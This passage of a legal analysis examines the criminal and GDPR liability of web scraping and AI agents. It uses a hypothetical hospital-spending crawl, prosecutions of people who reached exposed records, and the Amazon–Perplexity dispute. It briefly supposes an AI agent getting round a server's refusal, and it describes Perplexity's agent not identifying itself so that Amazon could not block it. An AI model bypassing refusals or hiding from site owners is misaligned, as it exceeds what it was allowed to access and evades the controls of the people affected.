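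The draft was open for comments until 30 October 2026 and may change. It covers scraping to train AI models, so it does not directly apply to a crawl that only compiles spending figures, though a regulator might expect similar precautions. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026) notes that the French regulator also published guidance on agentic systems that month. It also says the EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would create an explicit legal basis for processing leftover sensitive data, subject to robust safeguards. noyb's *AI* (2026) reports that member states have since approved a GDPR change, which noyb thinks creates massive loopholes for AI.

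Under the current rules, whether the company in version A was negligent would depend largely on its precautions. If it had limited the crawl to hospitals' financial pages, filtered out text that looked like correspondence and checked samples, collecting 40 letters in 50,000 pages might be an accident without fault. If it saved everything without checking, a regulator could say that any company crawling hospital websites must realise it may collect patient information. Audits of AI training datasets have already found private records, which makes the risk harder to deny.

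### What a collector must do on finding the letters

The GDPR has no special procedure for a company that finds another organisation's leaked records, but its general duties apply. The most important is the duty to erase data it has processed unlawfully. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied that duty in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, two days after the *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment.

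SCHUFA copied notices from a public insolvency register and kept them for three years, although the register deleted them after six months. The Court held that keeping them beyond the six months was unlawful and that SCHUFA had to erase them. A company is therefore not entitled to keep a record just because it was public when the company copied it. The argument for deletion is stronger for a patient's letter, which the hospital never meant to publish.

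The hospital normally has to report its own leak to the regulator, within 72 hours of learning of it if feasible. The GDPR does not clearly require the scraper's operator to alert the hospital. But regulators consider whether a company tried to limit the harm, cooperated with them and reported its own breach, so staying silent is risky. In Britain, telling the hospital promptly would also support a defence that the hospital would have let the operator keep the data briefly before deleting it.

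A sensible operator would stop requests to that server and restrict access to the letters. It could record the addresses and times of the requests, which should usually be enough for the hospital to find the fault. After contacting the hospital, it should delete the letters, including any copies in backups and derived datasets. If a model has already been trained on the letters, deleting them may not be enough, since developers cannot easily make a model unlearn them.

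A regulator may still take action against a collector that deletes the data promptly. Under the December 2023 judgments, a regulator can fine a company only if it was at fault. But a regulator can also issue a reprimand or order a company to comply, and the GDPR's list of those powers does not mention fault. The EDPB adopted guidelines in September 2026 on when regulators should choose a fine over these other measures.

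### Versions A to D: crimes and fines

The table covers versions B and C with and without an employee who saw the warning or refusal at the time. The British column covers only section 170, and the last column covers only EU fines. Britain has its own version of the GDPR, and the 2023 judgments do not bind its courts.

| Version | Crime: Britain | Crime: US Stored Communications Act | Crime: Austria and Germany | Fine: EU |
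|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nobody notices | None, unless staff saw the risk at launch | None | None | Possible if precautions were poor |
| B: log line says letters look private | Likely if an employee read it and carried on unreasonably; otherwise as A | None if the public could open the letters | Unlikely without a plan to profit or cause harm | Likely if the company ignored or never checked such warnings |
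| C: agent gets round a refusal | Likely if an employee understood the refusal; otherwise as A | Possible only for stored messages that the public could not readily open | Unlikely without a plan to profit or cause harm | Likely, especially if nobody had told the agent to stop at refusals |
| D: staff find and keep the letters | Likely, for retention | None for keeping them | Possible if staff use or sell them | Very likely grounds for one |

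The difference between crimes and fines is clearest in Version B. If no employee reads the log, it is hard to find a person who was reckless. But running a crawl on hospital websites without checking its warnings is a good example of negligence, and a regulator does not have to show which employee should have checked.

Version D is the worst for the company, although nobody there did anything wrong when the agent opened the letters. In Britain, staff who recognise the letters and keep them for the company's use are knowingly retaining personal data without the hospital's consent. They would struggle to show that they reasonably believed the hospital would have agreed. Someone who merely puts off deleting the letters is also at risk, because the offence does not require them to read, sell or use anything.

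In the EU, continuing to store health data after discovering it would probably count as an intentional breach. The hospital's failure would not excuse the company, and a regulator could fine both. In Germany, storing the letters counts as processing, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the letters were not publicly accessible and that staff acted for payment or meant to profit or cause harm.

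The result in version D could also differ among the company's employees. A technician who finds the letters, reports them and asks for permission to delete them has a good defence to a British charge, but a manager who replies that the letters might be useful one day does not have that defence, even if the manager had nothing to do with the crawl.

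## What has happened to people who came upon exposed records?

The statutes leave much to the discretion of police, prosecutors and courts. Seven cases from six countries show how they have used that discretion. In each case, someone reached, or tried to reach, records that the holder had not meant to publish. Most of these people needed only a web browser or a short program.

| Person | Records | Method | Charge | Outcome |
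|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Auernheimer, United States, 2010 | 114,000 email addresses | A program that tried serial numbers in a web address | Conspiracy to break the CFAA; identity fraud | Conviction, reversed in 2014 because the trial was in the wrong state |
| Olivier Laurelli, France, 2012 | A government agency's internal documents | A Google search, then browsing through folders | Fraudulent entry and remaining; theft | Conviction for remaining and theft; €3,000 fine |
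| Daniel Cuthbert, United Kingdom, 2004 | None, because the server refused | An edited web address | Unauthorised access | Conviction; £400 fine |
| A 19-year-old, Nova Scotia, Canada, 2018 | About 7,000 documents | Counting up document numbers | None, after an arrest | Police dropped the case |
| National Party staff, New Zealand, 2019 | Extracts from an unpublished budget | The website's own search box | None | Police saw no apparent offence |
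| Josh Renaud, Missouri, 2021 | Teachers' Social Security numbers | Reading a page's source code | None | The prosecutor declined to charge |
| Christopher Duff, New South Wales, 2025 | 8,769 court documents (alleged) | A registered account and a scraper (alleged) | Four counts of accessing restricted data | Not-guilty plea; undecided when last reported in September 2026 |

None of the seven cases quite matches the hospital-spending crawl, because in each one a person decided what to request. But they show what kind of evidence can establish what a person knew, and how much can depend on facts that appear nowhere in the statutes.

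### Email addresses on AT&T's website

In 2010 AT&T was the only mobile network for Apple's new iPad. Each iPad's SIM card had a serial number of 19 or 20 digits. When AT&T's website recognised the number, it opened a login page with the customer's email address already filled in. The page's web address included the serial number.

Daniel Spitler found exposed email addresses after buying an iPad SIM card to use in another device. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Andrew Auernheimer* (2014), he had to make his browser identify itself as an iPad before a web page would open. He then changed the serial number by one digit, and somebody else's email address appeared. He wrote a program to repeat this, and Auernheimer, whom he knew only from chat rooms, helped him improve it. Within days it had collected 114,000 addresses. While the program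 was still running, Auernheimer emailed journalists. He gave the list to a reporter at Gawker, a news site, which published a few addresses with parts hidden.

A federal jury in New Jersey convicted Auernheimer in November 2012, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

Prosecutors had plenty of evidence about Auernheimer's state of mind. In its appeal brief, the US government (2013) relied on Spitler's testimony that he knew AT&T did not want him to have the addresses, and on Auernheimer's description of the collection as "theft". When FBI agents searched his home, his laptop was running a command to erase its disk. He told them he did not want anything on it to implicate himself or others.

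Auernheimer's use of the word "theft" is weaker evidence of his intent than it seems. He was trying to interest journalists, and the email that offered Reuters staff details of the "method of theft" also called the problem an "information leak". The government conceded that calling something theft does not make it so, but argued that the word showed his intent. That is a fair inference, although he was boasting and may not have thought much about whether he had permission.

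The government also argued that nobody could have found the addresses by accident, because no search engine listed them and no page linked to them. A crawler that only follows links would not have reached them. One that tries successive numbers in web addresses might have, but it would also have had to identify itself as an iPad.

The appeal judges reversed the conviction in April 2014 because the case should not have been tried in New Jersey. Neither man had been there during the events, AT&T's servers were in Texas and Georgia, and only about 4% of the addresses belonged to New Jersey residents. The judges therefore did not decide whether collecting the addresses was a crime. But they said in a footnote that New Jersey's computer-crime law requires proof that someone got round a password or another barrier in the code, and that they had seen no evidence of this. They wrote that the program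 had "scraped information that AT&T unintentionally published".

The footnote does not bind other courts, and it concerns state law, not the CFAA. The government also saw the case differently, regarding the iPad disguise and the borrowed serial numbers as ways of breaking a restriction in the code. Still, the judges' description would fit the hospital letters even better, because nobody needed a disguise to open them.

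Prosecutors used New Jersey law because the maximum sentence under the CFAA is higher when the offence furthers another crime. They chose a New Jersey offence that combines unauthorised access with disclosing the data, so giving the list to Gawker turned a misdemeanour into a felony. Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic filed a brief on behalf of the Digital Media Law Project, arguing that the conviction was improper because prosecutors had escalated the charge over the alleged disclosure (Cyberlaw Clinic, *Third Circuit Vacates Andrew Auernheimer’s CFAA Conviction*, 2014).

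The trial judge's directions on the New Jersey offence also lowered the standard of fault on authorisation to something close to negligence. She told jurors that this element was met if "a reasonable person would know" that the access was unauthorised. However, the jury also had to find that Auernheimer had joined the conspiracy knowing its aim and intending to achieve it.

### A login page in France

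Laurelli, who wrote online as Bluetouff, found his documents through a complex Google search that led him into the extranet of ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and workplace safety. An extranet is a private website for an organisation's staff and partners. This one normally required a password, but a technical fault let him in without one.

According to the judgment of the Cour de cassation (2015), France's highest court for criminal cases, he told investigators that he then worked his way up through the folders to the home page, where he saw that the site asked for a username and password. He also told them that he made a 7.7-gigabyte archive, used about 250 megabytes of it for an article on legionnaires' disease, and gave documents to another writer.

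The trial court acquitted him, and the prosecutor appealed. In February 2014 the Paris court of appeal held that he had not entered fraudulently, because he got in through the agency's fault. But it convicted him of stealing the data he downloaded and of fraudulently remaining in the system, since he knew after seeing the login page that he was not supposed to be there.

Laurelli's lawyers argued that a login box on the home page did not show that every document on the site was confidential. They said an owner who leaves data unprotected should have to warn visitors clearly to keep out. They also argued that copying a file is not theft, because the owner still has it. The Cour de cassation rejected the appeal in May 2015 with little discussion of these points. The court considered it sufficient that Laurelli had stayed in the system after discovering that it was protected, and had taken data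 that he used without the owner's consent.

The argument about the login box deserved a fuller answer. Many websites have a login for members alongside pages that anyone may read, so a visitor who sees the box cannot always infer that the rest of the site is private. The argument was weaker for Laurelli, who had seen both the login box and the folders of an agency's internal site.

His own statements supplied much of the case against him. He told investigators that he had noticed the access controls on the home page, whereas server logs might have shown only that he opened it. With an automated crawl, the log may show that the software downloaded a login page even though no person looked at it.

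Watin-Augouard, in *Data theft the French Court of Cassation refines the Godfrain law*, reads the judgment to mean that browsing a system becomes fraudulent once the visitor realises it is protected. Other French commentators disliked the result. *Le droit pénal de la fraude informatique, nouvel ami des censeurs* ("Computer-fraud law, the censors' new friend") warned that a law written during a panic about hackers could be used for censorship.

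### A refused request in London

Cuthbert, a 28-year-old security tester at a bank, gave £30 on New Year's Eve 2004 to a website collecting for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami. The site was slow and looked amateurish, and he worried that it was a fake designed to steal card details. He therefore typed ../../../ into the address bar, which would have moved him up three folders on a badly protected server, but this server rejected the request.

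According to The Register's *Security pros savage Tsunami hacker verdict* (2005), Cuthbert did nothing more, but he had set off an alarm at BT, the telecoms company that ran the donation system. BT called the police, who traced him easily because he had just given the site his name and address.

In SCL's *Computer Misuse Prosecutions*, Peter Sommer, an expert witness for the defence, says Cuthbert panicked in the interview and blamed the bank's testing equipment before giving a more accurate account. Sommer thinks this partly explains why prosecutors brought the case. They may also have worried that doubts about the site's security would reduce donations.

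The prosecution accepted that Cuthbert had no malicious motive. District Judge Quentin Purdy still convicted him, "with some considerable regret" (Oates, 2005, *Tsunami hacker convicted*). The judge found that Cuthbert had intended to gain unauthorised access, and iTnews' *The Cuthbert conviction* quotes Purdy's view that such access is an offence "however praiseworthy the motives". Cuthbert had to pay £600 in costs on top of his fine, and he lost his job because of his arrest.

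Cuthbert never saw an exposed record, but the British offence does not require access to succeed, so his case is a warning for operators whose AI agents edit web addresses to see what happens. He tried to reach files outside the folders the server was publishing, and the judge accepted that nobody had consented to that. If an operator tells an agent to send such a request, or knows that it will, the operator is in a worse position than if the agent had tried the next document number, such as page 10452 after page 10451.

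A bad motive did not automatically help prosecutors either. A month later the teenager in *Lennon*, who had flooded his former employer with emails, first came to court in Wimbledon. Prosecutors pointed to his obvious wish to do harm, but the judge kept to the wording of the Act and let him go. The High Court later ruled against him on the question of consent, so motive can matter indirectly when it affects what an owner would have agreed to.

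### Three cases that never reached a trial

The Nova Scotia case is the closest to version A of the hospital-spending crawl, in which nobody notices the letters. The province ran a website where people could read documents released under freedom-of-information law. Each document had a number in its web address. In March 2018 a 19-year-old wrote a short script that went through the numbers and saved whatever came back, about 7,000 documents. Officials had left personal information in around 250 of them because those documents were meant only for the people who had requested them.

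He said he had been looking for material about a dispute between the province and its teachers, and had assumed everything on a public-records site was public. Police searched his family's home in April and arrested him for unauthorised use of a computer. In May they announced they would not lay charges, because he had not intended to commit an offence.

That fits the Canadian statute, under which an honest belief in a right to the documents is a defence. The belief is also reasonable when the purpose of the site is to publish documents. An operator who used a nearly identical script to count through the numbers on a hospital's patient portal could not reasonably believe the same.

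The people in the New Zealand case knew much more. In May 2019 the Treasury was preparing a copy of its website for budget day, and the search tool on the live site had indexed the copy. Anyone who searched for the right words could see headings and short extracts from the unpublished budget. Staff of the opposition National Party discovered this, ran many searches, and pieced together some of the figures, which the party released two days before the budget.

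The head of the Treasury said someone had "deliberately and systematically hacked" it, and compared the roughly 2,000 searches to repeated attacks on a bolted door. Within two days, police had told the Treasury that the searches did not appear unlawful.

A likely explanation for this outcome is that using a public search box is authorised access, whatever it returns. The searchers' innocence can hardly explain it, because they knew that budgets are secret until the finance minister presents them, and New Zealand's access offence requires only recklessness about permission. If the search was authorised, the case supports the argument that a misplaced file on a public server is open to the public. But the police did not publish detailed legal reasoning, and another police force might treat a patient's letter differently from a budget.

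Renaud, a journalist at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, was looking at a Missouri state website for checking teachers' qualifications when he found that the pages' source code contained the teachers' Social Security numbers in a lightly encoded form. A browser has to download a page's source code to display the page, so every visitor had already received the numbers and could view the code in their browser. He checked the finding with a few of the teachers and a computer-security professor. The newspaper told the state and waited until officials had removed the pages before publishing its story in October 2021.

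The governor, Mike Parson, called him a hacker and asked for a criminal investigation. In February 2022 the local prosecutor, Locke Thompson, declined to bring charges. He said there was an argument that someone had broken the law, but that the issues had been resolved by other means.

Thompson's caution has some basis in Missouri's statute, which covers people who access a computer and examine information about someone else without authorisation, or without reasonable grounds to believe they have it. An unreasonable mistake about authorisation may therefore be no defence. Renaud seems to have had good grounds for thinking he could read what the state's server had sent him, but he had no court ruling to confirm it.

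In all three places, the government that had exposed the records made the accusation, and did so before officials had publicly explained how the records got out. An organisation that has just discovered a leak has an interest in calling it a hack. Police who start from that description may treat a teenager's use of a script as hacking until somebody looks at how the website worked.

### Questions to ChatGPT

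The case against Duff involves a kind of scraper that people with little programming experience can now build. Prosecutors allege that he downloaded documents from New South Wales's online court registry between 29 January and 20 March 2025, the dates given in iTnews' *Man charged in connection with court document data breach*. The documents included details of children and orders protecting people from violence. Lang's *Smartphone ban for alleged hacker after massive breach* reports that the downloads went through a registered account, which officials blocked on 20 March. Officials found no personal information from the files online, according to Farid's *Hacking suspect nabbed over court file data breach*.

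At a hearing in September 2026, prosecutors alleged that Duff had used ChatGPT to write the scraper, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site. The court heard that he had been trying to help a friend who was going through bankruptcy. His counsel, Daniel McMahon, said there might be no dispute that Duff was responsible for some of the conduct, but argued that the prosecution must prove Duff knew he was unauthorised, and that recklessness was not enough. The wording of the New South Wales offence supports that argument. The court adjourned the case for two weeks, with a longer hearing possibly to follow.

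Unlike the others, Duff allegedly used a login. That helps the prosecution show that an access control system protected the documents, as New South Wales law requires. But a registered user has permission to open some material, so the prosecution must also show that these documents were outside Duff's permission and that he knew it. Bulk downloading does not settle either point, since a user could automate the collection of files he was free to open one by one.

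Prosecutors want to use Duff's conversations with ChatGPT as evidence. They say he asked it for legal advice and for "coaching" on what to tell the police. McMahon said his client had asked whether what was done was unauthorised or a crime. Police prosecutors told the judge that Australian courts had not yet considered using generative AI records to prove motive.

Prosecutors have long used people's messages to prove what they knew, as they did with Auernheimer's chats with Spitler. Questions to a chatbot may be more candid, because the user is not showing off to friends. But a person who asks whether something is unauthorised is not sure of the answer. That doubt could help prove recklessness in New Zealand, while in New South Wales it could help the defence unless the prosecution can show that the person really knew or chose not to find out.

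If the chatbot replied that the files were off limits and the user carried on, the log would be much stronger evidence that he knew his access was unauthorised, although chatbots make mistakes and he might say he did not believe it. If it replied that registered users may download anything they can open, the log would support a claim that he made an honest mistake.

The date of a question also matters, because one asked before the first download could show what the user thought when he began. Prosecutors say Duff sought legal advice when his login was blocked and before police charged him. The alleged downloads were over by then, so questions from that period may show only that he had become worried. They would be more useful to the prosecution if they referred to what he had known earlier.

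The requests for code may be better evidence of intent than the requests for legal advice. Someone who asks for a script to save the documents in a friend's case has a different aim from someone who asks for a script to try every case number. An operator creates a similar record whenever they give an AI agent a goal or correct its behaviour.

### Which facts were part of the offence?

Signs of a barrier mattered most legally, even where the offence does not require a barrier. In Laurelli's case, the login page was evidence that the agency had not consented to his access and that he knew this. In the three cases that ended without charges, nobody had to get past a password.

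In France, carrying on after noticing a problem can itself be the crime, because the law punishes remaining in a system. In the other countries, it is evidence of what the person knew when they made later requests. Stopping does not always help, because the offence may already be complete, as it was when Cuthbert stopped within minutes. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit said that the CFAA offence is complete even if the offender never looks at the information, so an operator who never read what their scraper collected would have to rely on lack of intent or on the access being authorised.

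None of these access offences depended on the number of records taken. The Nova Scotia teenager who took about 7,000 documents never faced trial, while Cuthbert was convicted without taking any. The number can affect the sentence, though. Auernheimer's trial judge held him responsible for the $73,167 that AT&T spent notifying its customers by post. That contributed to a recommended sentence of 33 to 41 months, and she imposed 41.

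Publication became part of the charge against Auernheimer only because of the New Jersey statute; the CFAA offence does not require it. Publication can still influence a prosecutor, and giving a reporter 114,000 working email addresses differs in practice from waiting for a state to fix its website before publishing a story. Auernheimer had told Spitler that he would inform AT&T, but he did not.

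Cuthbert's good motives did not protect him, and New Zealand's police apparently saw no crime in searches made for political advantage. Some offences require a purpose such as fraud, but ordinary unauthorised access usually does not. Motive is more likely to affect whether prosecutors bring a case and how severe the sentence is. It can also be evidence of what the person believed. For example, the teenager's interest in the teachers' dispute made it easier to accept that he was not looking for private information.

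People's behaviour afterwards also counted against them. Cuthbert's false story and Auernheimer's attempt to wipe his disk were not part of any access charge, but a jury may treat such behaviour as a sign of guilty knowledge. It is poor evidence of what someone thought at the time of the access, because an innocent person may also panic when the police arrive.

The uncharged cases set no precedent. Police do not establish that conduct was lawful by dropping an investigation, and the Missouri prosecutor expressly left that question open. Cuthbert's conviction does not bind other courts because it came from a magistrates' court, although iTnews expected it to set a precedent. The ruling in Auernheimer's appeal is binding only on where a trial may take place. Of the seven cases, only Laurelli's produced a ruling on the offence itself from a country's highest court, and that ruling depended on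 a person having seen a login page and understood what it meant.

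## If some private records are bound to turn up, is a large crawl reckless?

In each of the seven cases, a person decided what to look for, but an operator who launches a crawl of ten million pages decides much less. They may have no reason to suspect that any particular page contains private records, yet be almost certain that the crawl will open some. Legal writers call this statistical knowledge. The usual example is a contractor who starts building a skyscraper, knowing from the industry's accident figures that a worker will probably die, but not who or when.

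The operator of a large crawl may know statistically that it will open some private records. Treating this as ordinary knowledge would mean that every large search engine knowingly opens private records, while disregarding it would let an operator ignore a harm that it had predicted quite accurately.

### How the risk grows

Suppose, for illustration, that one web page in 100,000 is an exposed record. A crawl of 50,000 pages would find half a record on average. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000, or about 39%.

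| Pages requested | Exposed records expected | Chance of at least one, if they are scattered | Chance of at least one, if they come in groups of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 1% |
| 500,000 | 5 | 99% | 12% |
| 10 million | 100 | Practically 100% | 92% |

The third column assumes exposed records are scattered at random. In practice they often sit together, as the 40 letters did on one server. The last column assumes they come in groups of 40, and that a crawl that finds one record in a group finds them all. The average number found is the same, but most small crawls find none and a few find 40. Even for a crawl of ten million pages, the chance of finding at least one record falls from "practically certain" to 92%.

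The rate also depends on where the operator sends the scraper. The hospital-spending crawl turned up 40 letters in 50,000 pages, or one in 1,250, which is 80 times the illustrative rate. An operator who crawls hospital websites cannot safely rely on an average for the whole web.

### One page or the whole crawl?

The risk per page is the same in every row of the table. A defence lawyer would point to that figure and a prosecutor to the total, but the statutes do not specify which is correct.

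If each request counts as a separate act, the defence has the stronger argument, because someone who opens a page with a one in 100,000 chance of being private is not aware of a high probability that it is private. But if the act is launching the crawl, the relevant risk is the combined risk of all its requests.

Both approaches have awkward results. If only the total risk of each crawl counts, a company could split ten million pages into 200 crawls of 50,000. Each crawl would have only a 39% chance of opening an exposed record, although the company would still expect to open 100 in total. If only the risk per page counts, a company could request 100 billion pages, expecting to open a million private records, and never be treated as taking more than a tiny risk.

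The risk taken at launch seems best measured across the whole crawl, because someone at the company decides which sites to crawl, how many pages to request and what to filter out, but nobody decides whether to open each page. That total risk should then be weighed against the benefit of the whole crawl.

American homicide law is only a partial guide. According to *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* (2011), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals has said that courts measure the probability and size of the potential harm "objectively", while the accused's culpability is a separate matter. On that approach, a prosecutor would first have to show that a crawl was in fact risky, and then that the operator knew it. An operator who worried a lot about a negligible risk would not be reckless. This approach does not settle whether to measure the risk per page or per crawl, because a typical homicide involves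 one dangerous act.

*Aggregation and Law*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, discusses factual and normative aggregation in criminal law separately. A similar distinction is useful for crawls. The combined chance of finding private records across ten million pages is a factual question, but deciding whether ten million acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one takes judgement.

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the American law professor Kenneth Simons defends the common view that statistical knowledge, such as knowing that a large activity will eventually harm someone, is usually much less culpable than knowing that an act will harm a particular person. A delivery company might be almost certain that one of its vans will have a fatal accident within ten years, but only because they make so many journeys. If each journey is reasonably safe and worth making, the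 company seems to have done nothing wrong, whereas a driver who sees a pedestrian in the road and drives on has done something terrible.

On this reasoning, a crawl of ten million pages isn't worse than one of 50,000 merely because it is sure to reach an exposed record. The larger crawl carries 200 times the risk, but it may also be 200 times as useful.

That is a good reason not to treat statistical certainty as knowledge. It is a weaker answer to a charge of recklessness, because benefits and precautions don't always grow in proportion to the risk. A company that wants hospital spending figures may find nearly all of them in the first few thousand pages, so the rest of the crawl adds risk but little useful data. A filter also takes about as much work to write for ten million pages as for 50,000, so not having one is harder to excuse in a larger crawl.

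Other theorists would place less weight on the kind of knowledge an operator has. Simons's *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* reviews a 2009 book in which Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue that criminal liability should always require conscious awareness of a risk, and that punishment should not depend on whether harm results. On their view, two operators who knowingly run the same crawl with the same 39% risk are equally blameworthy, even if only one of them comes across a patient's letter. They would not consider an operator who never thought about the risk criminally culpable.

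Alexander and Ferzan would also attach liability only to the last act of risk creation, which is hard to identify in a crawl. It could be the launch, but an operator who can still pause the software has not yet given up control. Alexander and Ferzan add in *Reflections on Crime and Culpability* that the duration of a culpable act affects how culpable it is. If so, running a crawl for a month could be more culpable than running it for an hour.

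### Which offences this affects

The debate matters most for offences that a person can commit recklessly. The American CFAA requires intention, which the Senate committee distinguished from practical certainty. The British and Australian access offences require knowledge that the access is unauthorised. The operator of a ten-million-page crawl intends to open pages it believes are public, and does not know that it lacks permission for any particular page. A prosecutor in London could still argue that the operator is sure some of the access will be unauthorised, but Simons's argument supports the defence.

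Section 252 of New Zealand's Crimes Act accepts recklessness about permission, so the operator need only recognise a real possibility that permission is lacking. The same is broadly true of section 170 of the UK's Data Protection Act, which accepts recklessness about obtaining personal data without the holder's consent. Neither provision sets a minimum percentage. An operator who calculates that a crawl has a 39% chance of opening a private record has plainly seen a risk, and one who puts it at 5% probably has too. The dispute is then whether taking the risk was reasonable.

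In both countries, the prosecution must still show that the operator saw a risk of collecting data that its holder had not agreed to release. Knowing that a crawl will collect some personal data is not enough, because people often publish personal data on purpose.

### How often private records turn up

Some of the best evidence comes from an audit of DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions for training AI models. Its curators took the image addresses from Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. They published the addresses instead of the images, so each user has to run a scraper to download the images. The DataComp datasets have had more than two million downloads.

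For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, 12.8 million samples, in April 2025. They used software to read text in the images and to flag names, card numbers and similar details. Many flags were wrong, so the researchers checked flagged samples themselves before counting them.

They found credit cards with names and security codes, passports, driving licences and US Social Security numbers. One image showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition.

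The most careful count was of résumés and job-application letters. A keyword search produced 3,770 samples, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After removing illegible and obviously fake documents, the researchers had 805. They matched 168 of these to real people by finding at least three shared details, such as a job title and a graduation year, on a LinkedIn profile or in another public source. Those 168 are about one in 76,000 of the samples searched. Hong and colleagues estimate that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents, and they regard this as a lower bound because their search missed some.

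One in 76,000 is close to the illustrative rate of one in 100,000, but the researchers counted personal information whether or not it had been exposed by mistake. People often post their own résumés for employers to read, and for many of the identity documents the researchers could not tell whether the owner had uploaded the image or it had leaked. The dataset also consists of images, so it would not include a patient's letter stored as an ordinary web page. The true rate of exposed records could therefore be higher or lower.

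The audit gives a more direct measure of how often website owners object. About 21% of the addresses no longer worked, and 19% of those failures were for lack of permission, so scrapers following the list were refused at about 4% of addresses. Some of the refused images still opened in an ordinary browser, which suggests that the sites had recognised and blocked the scraper. One website that supplied 0.4% of the dataset now shows a login page. An operator using an old list should expect that some owners have since changed their minds.

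Medical records have turned up too. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of about five billion images. When the person asked for the records to be removed, one of LAION's authors replied that the website hosting them was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". That may be fair for a dataset that lists the addresses of images, but it would be a poor answer from an operator who had downloaded the records. After such a complaint, no operator could say that the risk had never occurred to them.

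### What a published audit changes

A published audit of CommonPool does not by itself make anyone reckless, since a small company may never have heard of the dataset. The audit is stronger evidence against a firm whose engineers discussed it by email, or whose business is building datasets. The jury may also infer awareness of the risk from a person's trade, and a defendant's claim that the risk never occurred to them becomes less believable with each new audit.

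Before the audit, CommonPool's curators had warned users in its documentation that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". An operator who read that sentence and ran the download script knew they risked collecting sensitive data, but not necessarily that they risked accessing anything without permission.

The effect on negligence is more direct. A regulator deciding whether to fine a company under the GDPR can consider what a careful company in that business would have known, so a widely reported audit counts even if nobody at the company read it.

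An audit can also help the defence. A company could cite the résumé figure to show that it had looked for evidence and reasonably thought the risk was low. But a figure for images from the whole web is weak evidence about hospital servers, and a company's own results are much better. If the staff in version D find 40 letters and then repeat the crawl with the same settings, they know the rate for those sites and can hardly say they expected a different result.

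A pilot run can easily miss private records that the full crawl would collect. Suppose the company had first tested 1,000 of the 50,000 pages, chosen at random. With 40 letters among the 50,000 pages, the test would have had only a 55% chance of including one. As a rule of thumb, finding no letters in 1,000 pages shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in 1,000, which still allows for about 150 letters in the full crawl.

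### When the risk is worth taking

A person who knowingly takes a justified risk is not reckless. Surgeons are not reckless merely because they know some patients will die in operations, nor are drivers merely because they know roads are dangerous. For a crawl, the justification depends mainly on its purpose, how burdensome precautions would have been, and what the operator planned to do with anything private it found.

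Hospital spending figures are a good reason to crawl hospital websites, since the public pays for many hospitals and has an interest in how they use the money. But a good purpose justifies only the risks that help achieve it. A crawler looking for spending figures has reason to follow links from a hospital's finance page, but not to try successive document numbers on a patient portal, or to request 50,000 pages if the figures are in 300 published reports.

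How much work a filter creates depends on what the operator does with the pages it flags. Suppose a filter catches 90% of private letters and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pages. In a crawl of ten million pages with 100 letters, it would catch 90 letters and flag about 100,000 harmless pages. At ten seconds a page, checking them all would take one person about seven weeks of full-time work. Deleting everything flagged would require no checking and lose only about 1% of the pages. For the hospital-spending crawl, the same filter would flag about 536 pages, 36 of them letters. One person could check those in an hour and a half, so it would be hard to argue that checking was too much trouble.

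A filter of this kind works only after the scraper has downloaded a page. It can stop the company from keeping a letter, which helps under section 170, but it cannot prevent the access that is punishable under section 252. To reduce that risk, the operator has to limit what the scraper requests. It could approve a list of sites, exclude portals and unlinked addresses, and program the scraper to stop when a server refuses access.

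Filters also fail. CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it misses at least 100 million images with human faces. They warn that incomplete filtering may be used against a company, because it shows that the company knew of the risk and did too little about it.

That warning is right that a filter may help to prove the company saw the risk. But a reasonably good filter is also strong evidence that taking the risk was justified, so the warning shouldn't put operators off using one. Without a filter, the operator can argue only that it never thought about private data, and few experienced scraping companies could make that argument convincingly. However, if a company tests a token filter, learns that it misses most letters and launches anyway, the test report is likely to be the prosecution's best evidence.

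A plan for handling private records can affect whether the risk was reasonable when the company launched the crawl, because it reduces the harm likely to result if the crawl collects any. If the company had arranged to delete patients' letters within a day and tell the hospital, the patients would have been at less risk than if it had meant to save everything and decide what to do with it later. The company must have made the plan before the launch, because what it does after finding the records cannot change whether the risk was reasonable at that time.

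In version A, the company has a good answer to a charge of recklessness in New Zealand or Britain if it kept to financial pages and had a working filter. But if someone there had predicted that patients' letters would turn up and decided that excluding them was not worth an afternoon's work, a prosecutor in either country would have a real case, even though nobody ever noticed the 40 letters.

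## Whose state of mind counts when an AI agent chose the route?

Computer-misuse offences apply to people and companies, not to software, so a court cannot convict an AI agent that opens a patient's letter. Even if the agent chose which web addresses to request, the prosecution must prove that a person or company had the required intention, knowledge or recklessness.

In the hospital-spending crawl, one company runs everything. Often, though, one firm develops the AI model, another sells an agent built on it, and a customer types in the goal. The customer knows what they asked for and the seller knows how the agent usually behaves, but perhaps neither knows which pages it opened. Shumaker, a law firm, says courts applying statutes that use words such as "knows", "intends" and "causes" may have to decide whose conduct and intent to attribute to an agent's actions.

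### Who accessed Amazon?

American appeal judges first faced a version of this problem in 2026, in Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on websites for the user. When someone asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

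Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the Comet browser's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and repeated this after the launch. Browsers normally send each website a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. A string revealing that an AI agent was at work would have let Amazon block the agent, and Perplexity chose not to send one. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's section 502.

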